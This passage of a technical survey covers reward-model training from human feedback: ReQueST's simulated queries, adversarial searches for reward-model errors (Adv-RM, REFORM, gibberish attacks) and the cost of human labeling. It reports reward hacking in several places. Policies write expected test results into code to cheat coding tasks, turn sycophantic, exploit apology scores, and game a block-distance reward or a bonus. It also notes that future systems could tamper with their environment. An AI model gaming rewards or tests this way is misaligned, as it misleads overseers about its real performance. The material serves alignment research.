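The researchers compared ReQueST with two methods that could only collect labels for states an agent had visited in training. In one method the agent acted at random, and in the other it maximized the current reward model's score, which amounts to on-policy labeling.

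In the navigation task, agents started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right, near the trap, during testing. Neither comparison method learned to recognize any unsafe states. Their agents got caught in the trap about 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. That agent reached the goal roughly 60% to 80% of the time, according to a graph in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), DeepMind's blog post about the work.

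The comparison methods had almost no way to learn what this test required. When the agents started from the same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse, because labels on real behavior were more useful there. In Car Racing, however, ReQueST did better even though training and test conditions were the same. It earned up to about 1,700 points, while the other methods earned less than 1,000. They rarely drove off the road, so they learned little about unsafe states.

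To separate the effect of the selection rules from that of being able to ask about any state, Reddy and colleagues also drew queries at random from the simulator. This did much worse than ReQueST in Car Racing, but only learned more slowly in navigation and digit recognition. Most of the gain in navigation therefore came from being able to ask about the trap at all.

They also removed one rule at a time.

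| Task | Effect of removing a rule |
|---|---|
| Digit recognition (uncertainty and novelty only) | Removing uncertainty hurt. Removing novelty hurt at first but helped later, when the novel images had become repetitive. |
| Navigation | Removing uncertainty hurt. Removing any other single rule did not. |
| Car Racing | Removing the lowest predicted reward hurt most, since it supplied examples of unsafe driving. |

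The navigation test measured the reward model's average accuracy on positions spread evenly over the map. The highest-reward rule seems unnecessary by that measure, but the average can hide a small region with wrongly high scores, which is what the rule is meant to find. The researchers also report that ReQueST as a whole greatly reduced the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good, but that result doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

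The simulated users add some doubt, at least in Car Racing. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated user there as a reward model trained on real demonstrations. That simulated user therefore has the same weakness on unusual material as other simulated labelers.

### Human contractors in a 3D world

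*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people. An agent with a first-person view had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Contractors first explored this world while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained the simulator on recordings of this exploration. A contractor then watched short simulated clips and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. These curves, called reward sketches, replaced the three-way labels of the original method.

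| Work | Material | People | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring safely | 15,000 recordings of up to about 15 seconds | 20 | 160 hours |
| First round of sketches | 500 clips of random actions | 1 | 8 hours |
| Second round of sketches | 200 clips, half optimized for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest | 1 | 2 hours |

Rahtz and colleagues also report about 90 seconds per sketch, which would make 17.5 hours for 700 sketches instead of 10. With either figure, exploration took at least 90% of the human time. A developer could reuse the simulator for other tasks in the same environment, which would spread the exploration time across those tasks.

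Across arenas of three sizes, training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent received the true reward for each apple and a penalty for each fall. Contractors caused all of the ReQueST falls by mistake while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to avoid the edge. Repeating the whole ReQueST procedure without the recordings that contained falls did not make the final agent significantly less safe.

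The safer agent was less capable. It ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three and an agent acting at random ate one.

In another version of the world, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two movable blocks. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and barely ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Its reward came from the sketches, so moving the blocks would not have increased its reward.

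The type of label mattered a great deal. When labelers gave only good, neutral or unsafe labels, the agent could barely eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A sketch also rewards approaching an apple, so the reward model could still learn from clips in which no apple was eaten.

Performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches. The researchers attribute many of the remaining failures to the simulator, in which apples flickered in and out of view and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colors. They used only the highest-reward and lowest-reward rules and did not measure the benefit of the 200 optimized clips separately. The study is therefore good evidence that people can train an agent from simulated footage, but only weak evidence that searching for extreme scores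 saves labels.

A search for high-scoring clips can miss failures unless it maximizes exactly the reward that the agent will pursue. In one case, the sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to one without eating it. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back. The search had maximized the reward model's predictions without the bonus, so it was not aimed at finding this behavior.

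### What the simulator and the labelers must be able to do

ReQueST makes training safe only if developers can also judge the models safely. Rahtz and colleagues found that the reward model's error on held-out sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly. They chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" environment, which was a computer program. They acknowledge that a developer could not do this where failure is dangerous.

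The simulator also needs data from situations close to the dangerous ones. A person can approach a cliff edge without falling, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor has no similar intermediate state between holding the cup and dropping it. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that recordings of plastic cups might help, if the simulator can generalize from them to porcelain.

Labelers then have to recognize danger in imperfect footage. The contractors were told to draw a reward of zero when a clip became too blurry to follow. Zero was also the reward for an uneventful view with no apple, so the reward model could learn that a danger obscured by blur was harmless. Letting contractors skip the clip would avoid this. Some dangers may also be invisible in clear footage, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems could tamper with their environment in ways people don't recognize.

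Kazantzidis and colleagues measured how well two people agreed on simulated driving. Of 600 pairs of clips, both people skipped 172, in part because the simulator had produced impossible images or the choice was ambiguous. When at least one clip showed unsafe driving and both people answered, they disagreed only 2% of the time, compared with 23% when both clips were safe. People can agree on clear danger if they are free to skip unclear cases, but the skipped cases take up time and leave gaps in the data. When the researchers deliberately corrupted answers on the dangerous pairs, the trained car's driving broke down once more than about 15% of those answers were wrong.

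### Later work on simulated behavior

Constructing clips can take longer than labeling them. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' Car Racing experiment, ReQueST needed more than three minutes to construct each 50-step clip, so a person would have waited about four hours for the 75 clips used to train its best overall model. The researchers instead took clips from five minutes of a person driving in the simulator and deliberately making mistakes. These clips were more varied than ReQueST's, and the agent trained with them earned more points, although the difference in points was only weakly significant over ten test runs ($p = 0.06$).

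Having the person drive before a reward model exists saves a lot of waiting, but the drives can't reveal errors in the reward model. The researchers suggest following the drives with a few rounds of optimized clips if enough computing power is available.

They also replaced the label on every step with comparisons between clips, as *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) had done. With equal labeling time, comparisons produced considerably better driving. When labelers also said whether each clip was safe, the time per comparison rose only from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds, and the trained car spent significantly less time on the grass.

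*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) asks labelers which of two simulated clips is more realistic and uses their answers to correct the simulator. Asking which clip shows better performance can teach the agent to rely on the simulator's mistakes. In the paper's maze example, the simulator lets an agent pass through a wall, and a labeler may choose the clip with this shortcut because the agent reaches the goal sooner. The method concentrates its questions where several versions of the simulator disagree.

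In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons with randomly chosen starting points raised it to 93.2%. A program with access to the true maze gave all the answers. Training a simulator from scratch this way took about a million comparisons, so the method is much better suited to repairing a simulator than to building one.

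Like a reward model, a simulator can go out of date as the policy changes. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai et al., 2026) trained robot policies inside a video model, which predicts camera images from the robot's movements. The researchers found that existing video models often showed a successful grasp when the real robot would have narrowly missed. A person judging that footage would reward a failure. The researchers added recordings of near misses to the training data and, after each policy update, retrained the video model on the new policy's real behavior. After two rounds, success rates on two real-world tasks had risen by 36.7 and 26.6 percentage points. The video model predicted the rewards, so the experiment did not test human judgment. Each update to the video model also required running the new policy in the real world, which ReQueST was designed to postpone.

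For current robots, people have judged simulated behavior mainly to test finished policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran robot policies inside a version of the Veo video model, and people marked each eight-second clip as a success or failure. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the simulated results ranked policies accurately in familiar scenes, but the predicted success rates were too low.

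The team also added hazards to the simulated scenes. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. Both behaviors occurred again when the team recreated the scenes with real props. The simulations let the team find dangerous behavior without putting anyone at risk, but the team used the clips to evaluate the policies, not to train a reward model. Objects sometimes appeared spontaneously in the footage, and the team could not yet generate consistent clips of a minute or more.

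The next step has been to remove the human judges. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) used a vision-language model to score simulated robot behavior, and its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with results from real robots. That correlation is for success at ordinary tasks, which is easier to recognize than an unfamiliar danger.

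## Searching for text that a reward model wrongly scores highly

When the outputs are text, a developer can search for a reward model's mistakes without building a simulator. The developer looks for answers that people would call bad but the reward model scores highly, and tries to correct those scores before a policy learns to exploit them. Researchers call this adversarial training.

A search program writes answers that the reward model scores highly, and the developer keeps those that seem bad. The developer pairs each one with a better answer to the same prompt, labels the pair, adds it to the original comparisons and refits the reward model. The search then starts again against the new reward model.

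Labels on such pairs are valuable because a surprising label changes the reward model more than an expected one. The label's gradient on the score gap is more than five times as large when the model scores the bad answer 3 points above the good one as when it scores the good answer 1.5 points higher.

### Finding failures through disagreement

As early as 2016, researchers proposed searching for answers on which reward models and people disagree. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, considered human labels too expensive for this. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to guess which high-scoring answers are bad.

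Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy, which starts as an ordinary language model. With $R_1$ for the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ for the score from the second reward model, and $T(x)$ for the average $R_1$ score of the starting model's answers to prompt $x$, the attacking policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

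The constant $C$ makes every answer below the threshold worth less than any answer above it. The researchers put both models' scores on a common scale and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

The large $\lambda$ matters because two reward models can give an answer different scores even when both rate it as good. Suppose the models score answer A at 4 and 1.5, and answer B at 1 and −1. The gap is larger for A, so a search with equal weights would select A. With $\lambda = 10$, the objective is −11 for A and 11 for B, so the search selects B, which the second model rates as bad.

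Bukharin and colleagues first tested the method with a 70-billion-parameter model simulating the labeler. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same labels in different orders. Under a strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target model scored the answer above average while the simulated labeler scored it far below average. On the training prompts, 93% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

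They also found that disagreement indicates poor quality only when it is extreme. Its correlation with the simulated labeler's score was −0.05 among the starting model's answers and −0.70 among the attacking policy's. Adv-RM therefore keeps an answer only if the two models disagree about it much more than they do about ordinary answers.

To build a comparison, the program labels the attacking policy's answer as worse than a starting-model answer with an above-average score, so that the preferred answer is reasonably good. The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, so they stopped. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacking policy's answers resembled one another.

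The method also worked against three leading public reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the judges disagreed with the reward model's ranking. For the last column, the researchers trained a policy against the reward model for three times the length of training that gave the best results.

| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Overoptimized policy, human judges |
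|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Of the three reward models, one gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a developer can't rely on a list of failures found in someone else's reward model.

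The repaired reward models made policy training more stable. With the simulated labeler, the best policy was only slightly better than before, but quality fell much less as training continued. With reward models trained on real preference data and language models as judges, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

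### When the assumed label is wrong

Adv-RM needs no new human labels because it assumes that the starting model's answer is always better than the attacking policy's. The human judgments in the table test this assumption. For the 340-billion-parameter model, judges preferred the attacking policy's answer or found the two similar in 21% of pairs. Adv-RM's labels for those pairs would be wrong or would rank answers of similar quality.

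Human labels are often no more reliable than assumed ones, but their errors go in both directions, while an assumed label always marks the unusual answer as worse. If some of the unusual answers are good and share a feature, such as being very brief, the reward model will learn to penalize that feature.

The assumption can fail when the second reward model is wrong, because a large disagreement shows only that at least one of the models is wrong. It can also fail on hard questions that the starting model usually answers incorrectly, because the supposedly better answer may be just as bad.

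The error rate is also likely to rise from one round to the next. Suppose the first search finds 90 bad answers that the target model overrates and 10 good ones that the second model underrates, so 10% of the assumed labels are wrong. If retraining fixes nine tenths of the real failures, the next search finds 9 bad answers and the same 10 good ones, and more than half of the labels are wrong. Stopping after two rounds limits this damage.

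In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how assuming labels, instead of checking them, affects a related method. They trained a detector to recognize exploitative answers from a reward model's internal representations, then used it to reduce the rewards for such answers during policy training. When they treated every answer from their attacking policy as exploitative, the final policy cheated on 27.9% of coding tasks, for example by writing the expected test results directly into its program. When they used task-specific checks to confirm which answers were exploitative, the rate was 19.8%. An automatic filter did about as well, at 18.4%, so careful filtering can sometimes replace checking.

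Other methods base their labels on firmer evidence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) studies reward models that check each step of a solution, and labels the attacker's steps by using an algorithm to compare them with a reference solution. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses existing human labels. It trains a language model to describe features that a reward model favors, then tests each description by adding the feature to a low-scoring answer and removing it from a high-scoring one. If a feature is unrelated to quality, a program adds it to answers that people had already rejected. The original human label applies to the new pair after a check that the preferred answer is still better.

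Asking people to label the pairs would also be affordable, because two rounds of Adv-RM produce only about 2,000 pairs, or 3% of the number in Stiennon and colleagues' data set. Even labeling a random sample of 100 pairs per round would be enough to show whether the assumption had failed, since it would give an error rate of 20% to within about 4 percentage points (one standard error).

### Using the reward model to find its own failures

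*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for bad answers that a reward model scores too high and good answers that it scores too low. The method doesn't need a second reward model.

To find bad answers with high scores, the researchers start with a policy trained on reversed preference labels, so that it tends to write bad answers. The program builds an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it considers the five tokens that this policy finds most probable and picks

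$$\underset{y_i}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \big[ r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \log \pi^-(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer so far, $\pi^-$ is the policy trained on reversed labels, and $\alpha$ sets how much the program favors probable text. Suppose one token gives a score of 0.8 and has a probability of 50%, while another gives 1.2 and has a probability of 5%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the program picks the second token, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ it picks the first. Considering ten or more tokens at each step exposed more failures but made the text less readable. To find good answers with low scores, the program instead guides a normally trained policy toward low rewards.

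Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier research suggested that such pairs strongly influence what it learns. A new answer counts as a failure if it reverses the ranking, for example when a rewritten bad answer outscores the original good one. They added two new comparisons for each selected pair, which increased the Anthropic data set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

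REFORM also relies on assumed labels. A policy trained on reversed labels usually writes bad answers, but the ones the reward model scores highest may happen to be good. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the generated answers had the intended quality, and they suggest that human labels could make the data more reliable.

The search was most useful for finding good answers with low scores, which random edits and prompts based on preset attributes mostly failed to find. Those simpler methods did about as well as the search at finding bad answers with high scores, which matter more for overoptimization.

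To test robustness, the researchers made preferred answers longer, repeated harmful words, misspelled them or put them in capital letters. On average, these changes reduced the repaired models' accuracy less than the original models', although the repaired models did slightly worse with capital letters. Policies trained with the repaired reward model were slightly less harmful according to Gemini, and their text was about as readable as before. But the researchers stopped the reinforcement learning early, so these results don't show whether the repaired model can withstand longer optimization.

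How a developer adds the new comparisons also affects the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. Retraining the model from scratch on the old and new data gave 67.0% accuracy, compared with 68.8% before the repair. Fine-tuning the existing model only on the new failures reduced accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than chance.

Editing the model directly may avoid this problem. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of matched good and exploitative answers to find the internal features associated with exploitation, then removes their influence from the final layer, which produces the score. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did, and it preserved general accuracy.

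### People who try to elicit bad answers

The crowdworkers who collected Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data also searched for failures, but they looked for harmful responses from the policy and never tried to raise a reward model's score. If a reward model already gives a harmful response a low score, labeling that response does little to correct the reward model's mistakes.

Reward models trained on data collected this way can also do badly on ordinary requests. Models trained mainly on the harmlessness data did much worse than chance at ranking responses by helpfulness, and those trained mainly on helpfulness data did equally badly at ranking them by harmlessness. Refusing is often better for a dangerous request but worse for an ordinary one. Models trained on both kinds of data learned to tell these requests apart, and larger models' performance depended less on the exact proportions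 of the data.

The results were still uneven. The policy's scores on harmful requests rose to the top of the range covered by the comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within that range. The policy became too cautious as a result, and Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by training it on a larger share of ordinary requests.

Automatically generated failures have had much smaller effects on ordinary inputs, partly because developers add them to a larger set of normal comparisons. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited existing answers by changing letters or words or inserting unrelated sentences, and penalized the reward model whenever an edited answer outscored the original. This needs no human labels because an irrelevant sentence shouldn't improve an answer.

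| Method | Ordinary comparisons | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| REFORM | Anthropic data | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| REFORM | BeaverTails data | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Tamber and colleagues, combined method | Average of RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences | 63.3% | 62.9% |

None of these changes is large. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep. REFORM's tests used only 512 pairs each, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

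People can find errors that are hard to detect automatically. Anthropic researchers wrote two answers to a question about US presidential elections, one that admitted ignorance and one that was fluent but subtly wrong. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. The three examples that a reward model misjudged most confidently in a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all had this form. A search for text on which two reward models disagree could easily miss such errors, because models trained on similar data may both favor confident text.

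Correcting a reward model's wrongly high scores requires labelers who can recognize the errors in the text. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. To catch errors in fluent text, a developer needs labelers with expert knowledge or enough time to check.

### Labeling the highest-scored ordinary answers

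A developer can also find overrated answers without an attacking policy, by sampling many answers from the current policy and asking people to judge the ones the reward model scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this choice. It concludes from a theoretical analysis that overoptimization comes mainly from the reward model's errors on high-reward outputs, and that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best outputs correctly.

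For one of their data sets, Bai and colleagues usually picked the highest-scoring of 16 answers for people to judge, which concentrates labels on answers that the reward model scores highly. The chance that at least one of the 16 is in the policy's top 1% by score is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, so people judge such answers about 15 times as often as they would with random sampling.

But this method rarely finds answers that the policy almost never writes. If one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model strongly favors, only about 0.16% of best-of-16 selections will have it. An attacking policy could learn to produce the flaw every time.

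The human judgments in Adv-RM show the same difference. Judges disagreed with the reward model on 79% to 100% of the attacking policy's pairs and on 18% to 24% of the overoptimized policy's. By this measure, adversarial search found at least three times as many errors per label. But the overoptimized policy's errors were ones that a trained policy had made. Many of the overoptimized policy's other answers were good, so labels on them could also teach the reward model to rank good answers, while Adv-RM's pairs mostly teach it to recognize bad ones.

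*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing a reward model before deployment by checking its top-scored answers against independent evidence of quality. The audit uses errors among these answers to predict when picking the best of n answers will exploit the reward model. A developer could use human labels on top-scored answers for both this audit and retraining.

### Whether a trained policy would reach these errors

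An adversarial search could use labels on text that no ordinary policy would write. For example, in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking policy and used a fixed substitution to turn its words into gibberish before the reward model scored them. A reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 gave the gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. All 800 attacks outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish scored −3.4, so the reward model did not simply favor unfamiliar text.

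An ordinary policy is unlikely to learn to produce this gibberish. Suppose the text is 2,000 tokens long and the starting model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20,000. A policy that reliably produced it would have a KL divergence of about 20,000. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty would be 198 points, far more than the 26-point gain. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value Bai and colleagues used, the penalty would be about 20 points, less than the gain, so it might not prevent the exploit on its own, although reward scales differ between models. But the policy would still have to discover the text in small steps, and most gibberish along the way would score badly. Zhang and colleagues' attacking policy started with the substitution already in place and had no KL penalty.

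Adv-RM's failures are less extreme, but they also differ from those that ordinary training produces. The overoptimized policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Ordinary policies do find some serious reward model errors on their own. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* documents a case in which the policy learned that apologies scored highly and kept exploiting this until training collapsed.

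Repairing a reward model's errors on unlikely text still affects later policies, so the objection is not decisive. Bukharin and colleagues found that such repairs allowed longer stable training. Tamber and colleagues trained policies against reward models repaired with misspellings, word changes and irrelevant sentences, most of which a policy would rarely produce. These policies stayed closer to their starting model than policies trained against the unrepaired reward model. An AI judge preferred their answers in about 46% of comparisons and the other policies' answers in 39% to 43%, a modest but statistically significant gain.

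Beigi and colleagues tested repairs on problems that ordinary training had caused. They trained Llama-3.1-8B policies on three tasks. The first column below shows how often a policy was sycophantic, measured by whether it abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score on the same task | Answer length in tokens | Cheating on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
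| None after imitating examples | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on Beigi and colleagues' attacks | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with their detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

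Both repaired reward models reduced all three problems, so the search found errors that affect real policies, or at least related ones. On sycophancy, Adv-RM did only slightly better than an average of several reward models. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that both of its reward models share.

Beigi and colleagues' attacks produced better training data than Adv-RM's. Their attacking policy had a KL penalty that kept its answers close to ordinary language, while Adv-RM's reward has no such penalty. This suggests that errors a policy can reach deserve more labels than distant ones. But the two searches differed in other ways too. For instance, Beigi and colleagues also trained their attacking policy to evade the detector.

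Repairing one error may help with others because they have a common cause. When Beigi and colleagues trained an attacking policy solely to cheat on coding tasks, its sycophancy rate also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Alternatively, any varied set of bad examples may make a reward model more cautious about unfamiliar text. Bukharin and colleagues found that a simpler method, which used answers to unrelated prompts as bad examples, also made training considerably more stable, though less so than Adv-RM. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding real failures.

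Repairs fix only some of a reward model's errors. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, simple edits could raise a rejected answer's score above the preferred answer's in 93% of cases before the repair and 63% after it. Word replacements suggested by a language model succeeded 99% of the time before the repair and 97% after it. So when Adv-RM stops because its own attack no longer works, that is weak evidence that other attacks will fail. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the policy still cheated on 32% of coding tasks even with the better of the two repaired models. A reward model repaired before training doesn't change while the policy trains, so the policy can learn to exploit the errors that remain.

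Some of the remaining errors don't need labels. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy training and argues that some can help. A developer with a limited labeling budget could give the attacking policy the same KL penalty as the real one and ask people to judge its highest-scoring answers. Labels would then go mainly to errors the real policy could reach, and people would recognize good answers that an automatic label would mark as bad.

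## What unusual outputs cost the people who label them

Most experiments measure savings by counting labels, which treats comparing two research reports as equal to comparing two one-line replies, though these are very different tasks for the people doing them. A fuller measure would include the wage, the time a comparison takes, the errors people make and the strain of reading the material.

### Time and price

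Short answers are quick to compare. For each of two data sets in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items. The median active time was 47 seconds per helpfulness judgment and 48 seconds per harmlessness judgment. Asking evaluators to explain their reasoning aloud afterward added about five minutes per item.

Stories take longer to label. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories and answered six questions about each pair. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Each student received $100 for the whole job, so the fastest earned roughly $56 an hour and the slowest $14. Such flat pay rewards haste, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that labelers under time pressure fall back on superficial features. It recommends pay that doesn't penalize careful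 thought.

Expert material costs far more to label. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired five experts at an average of $31 an hour to rank AI-written reports on research questions. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. A ranking of three contains three pairwise comparisons, so each comparison took about 16 minutes and cost about $8. When the experts also rated each report's relevance, completeness and citations, the time rose to 90 minutes.

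At the same wage, 10,000 comparisons would take about 130 hours and cost $4,000 at 47 seconds each, or about 2,600 hours and $82,000 at 16 minutes each. A policy that learns to write longer or more technical answers therefore makes its labels more expensive. These studies don't show how much longer people need to label an unusual output than an ordinary one of the same length, and nobody seems to have measured this for text.

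### How often people agree

When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four outputs themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their contractors 38% of the time on the sentiment of story continuations and 46% of the time on summaries. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons between two responses.

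Newer figures for agreement among experts are not clearly higher. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three expert judgments on each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was highest for law and regulation and lowest for the arts and daily life.

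These percentages are hard to compare because random choices would agree 25% of the time when there are four options and 50% when there are two. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the judges' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, assuming that random choices would favor every option equally.

| Material | Judges | Options | Agreement | Share of distance from chance |
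|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and story continuations | Researchers with each other | 4 | 60% | 47% |
| Summaries | Researchers with contractors | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Story continuations, judged on sentiment | Researchers with contractors | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Assistant responses | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 26% |
| Research reports | Experts with each other | 2 | 71.4% | 43% |
| Short stories by leading models | Students with each other | 2 | 51.9% | 4% |

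The students in the bottom row agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They were judging stories by GPT-5, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, and both stories in a pair were usually good. An earlier study with the same rubric included much weaker stories. Its averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.27 for an average of five readers in the newer study.

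Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern with research reports. Their experts agreed on 55% of pairs, counting pairs where only one expert called a tie as disagreements. Agreement was substantially higher when the comparison included only three systems of clearly different quality. The paper also reports 82.9% agreement with half credit for one-sided ties, but half credit could raise 55% to at most 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a more lenient rule.

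This matters for on-policy labels because an optimized policy tends to produce pairs of good answers. Bai and colleagues' reward model was less accurate on such pairs, and people evidently struggle with them too.

Labelers can disagree without making mistakes. Six of the seven students had at least one criterion, such as engagement or authenticity, that matched their overall preferences fairly well. The criterion differed from student to student, which suggests that each student consistently applied their own standard. All seven agreed on at least three pairs, but coin flips would have produced about one such pair, so this agreement is weak evidence of a shared standard.

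Filtering makes some published agreement figures look much better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report an agreement score of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They collected three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if even those differed widely. This filter cleans up a general data set, but a developer who applied it to labels on unusual outputs might discard many of the comparisons the selection rule was designed to find.

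### What a less accurate label is worth

Suppose a developer has no idea which of two answers is better. If a label is right with probability $q$, the information it provides, in bits, is

$$I(q) = 1 + q \log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A label that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, and one that is right 70% of the time provides about 0.12. If the less accurate label also takes twice as long, it requires about nine times as much labor per bit (0.53/0.12 × 2). A selection rule that cut the number of labels by 80% in a simulation would then require about 1.8 times as much labor as random selection (0.2 × 9).

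The agreement figures give a rough estimate of $q$. If two labelers make independent errors and each is right with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The experts' 71.4% agreement on research reports implies that each was right about 83% of the time, so each label provides 0.34 bits. The students' 51.9% agreement implies that each was right about 60% of the time, which gives 0.03 bits per label. This calculation assumes that one answer is really better. If people simply have different tastes, each label still shows one person's taste, but there is no correct answer to find by collecting more labels.

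Repeating labels is an expensive way to fix errors. If each label on a pair is right 70% of the time, a developer needs nine labels for the majority to be right 90% of the time. Labeling nine different pairs once each is usually more useful for training a reward model, since each label provides information about a new comparison.

Harder labels can still be worth buying, because easy ones often add little to what the reward model has already learned. Suppose the reward model gives one answer in an easy pair a 95% chance of being better, and that probability is accurate. A label that is right 90% of the time then provides only about 0.12 bits, the same as the less accurate label on a hard pair where the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance. The hard label therefore costs only twice as much per bit, because it takes longer. A policy-focused developer might pay that if the hard pair,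 unlike the easy one, shows what the optimized policy will produce.

### Fatigue and drift

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the order of the questions can affect the answers, as can fatigue and boredom. Few studies have measured these effects in preference labeling.

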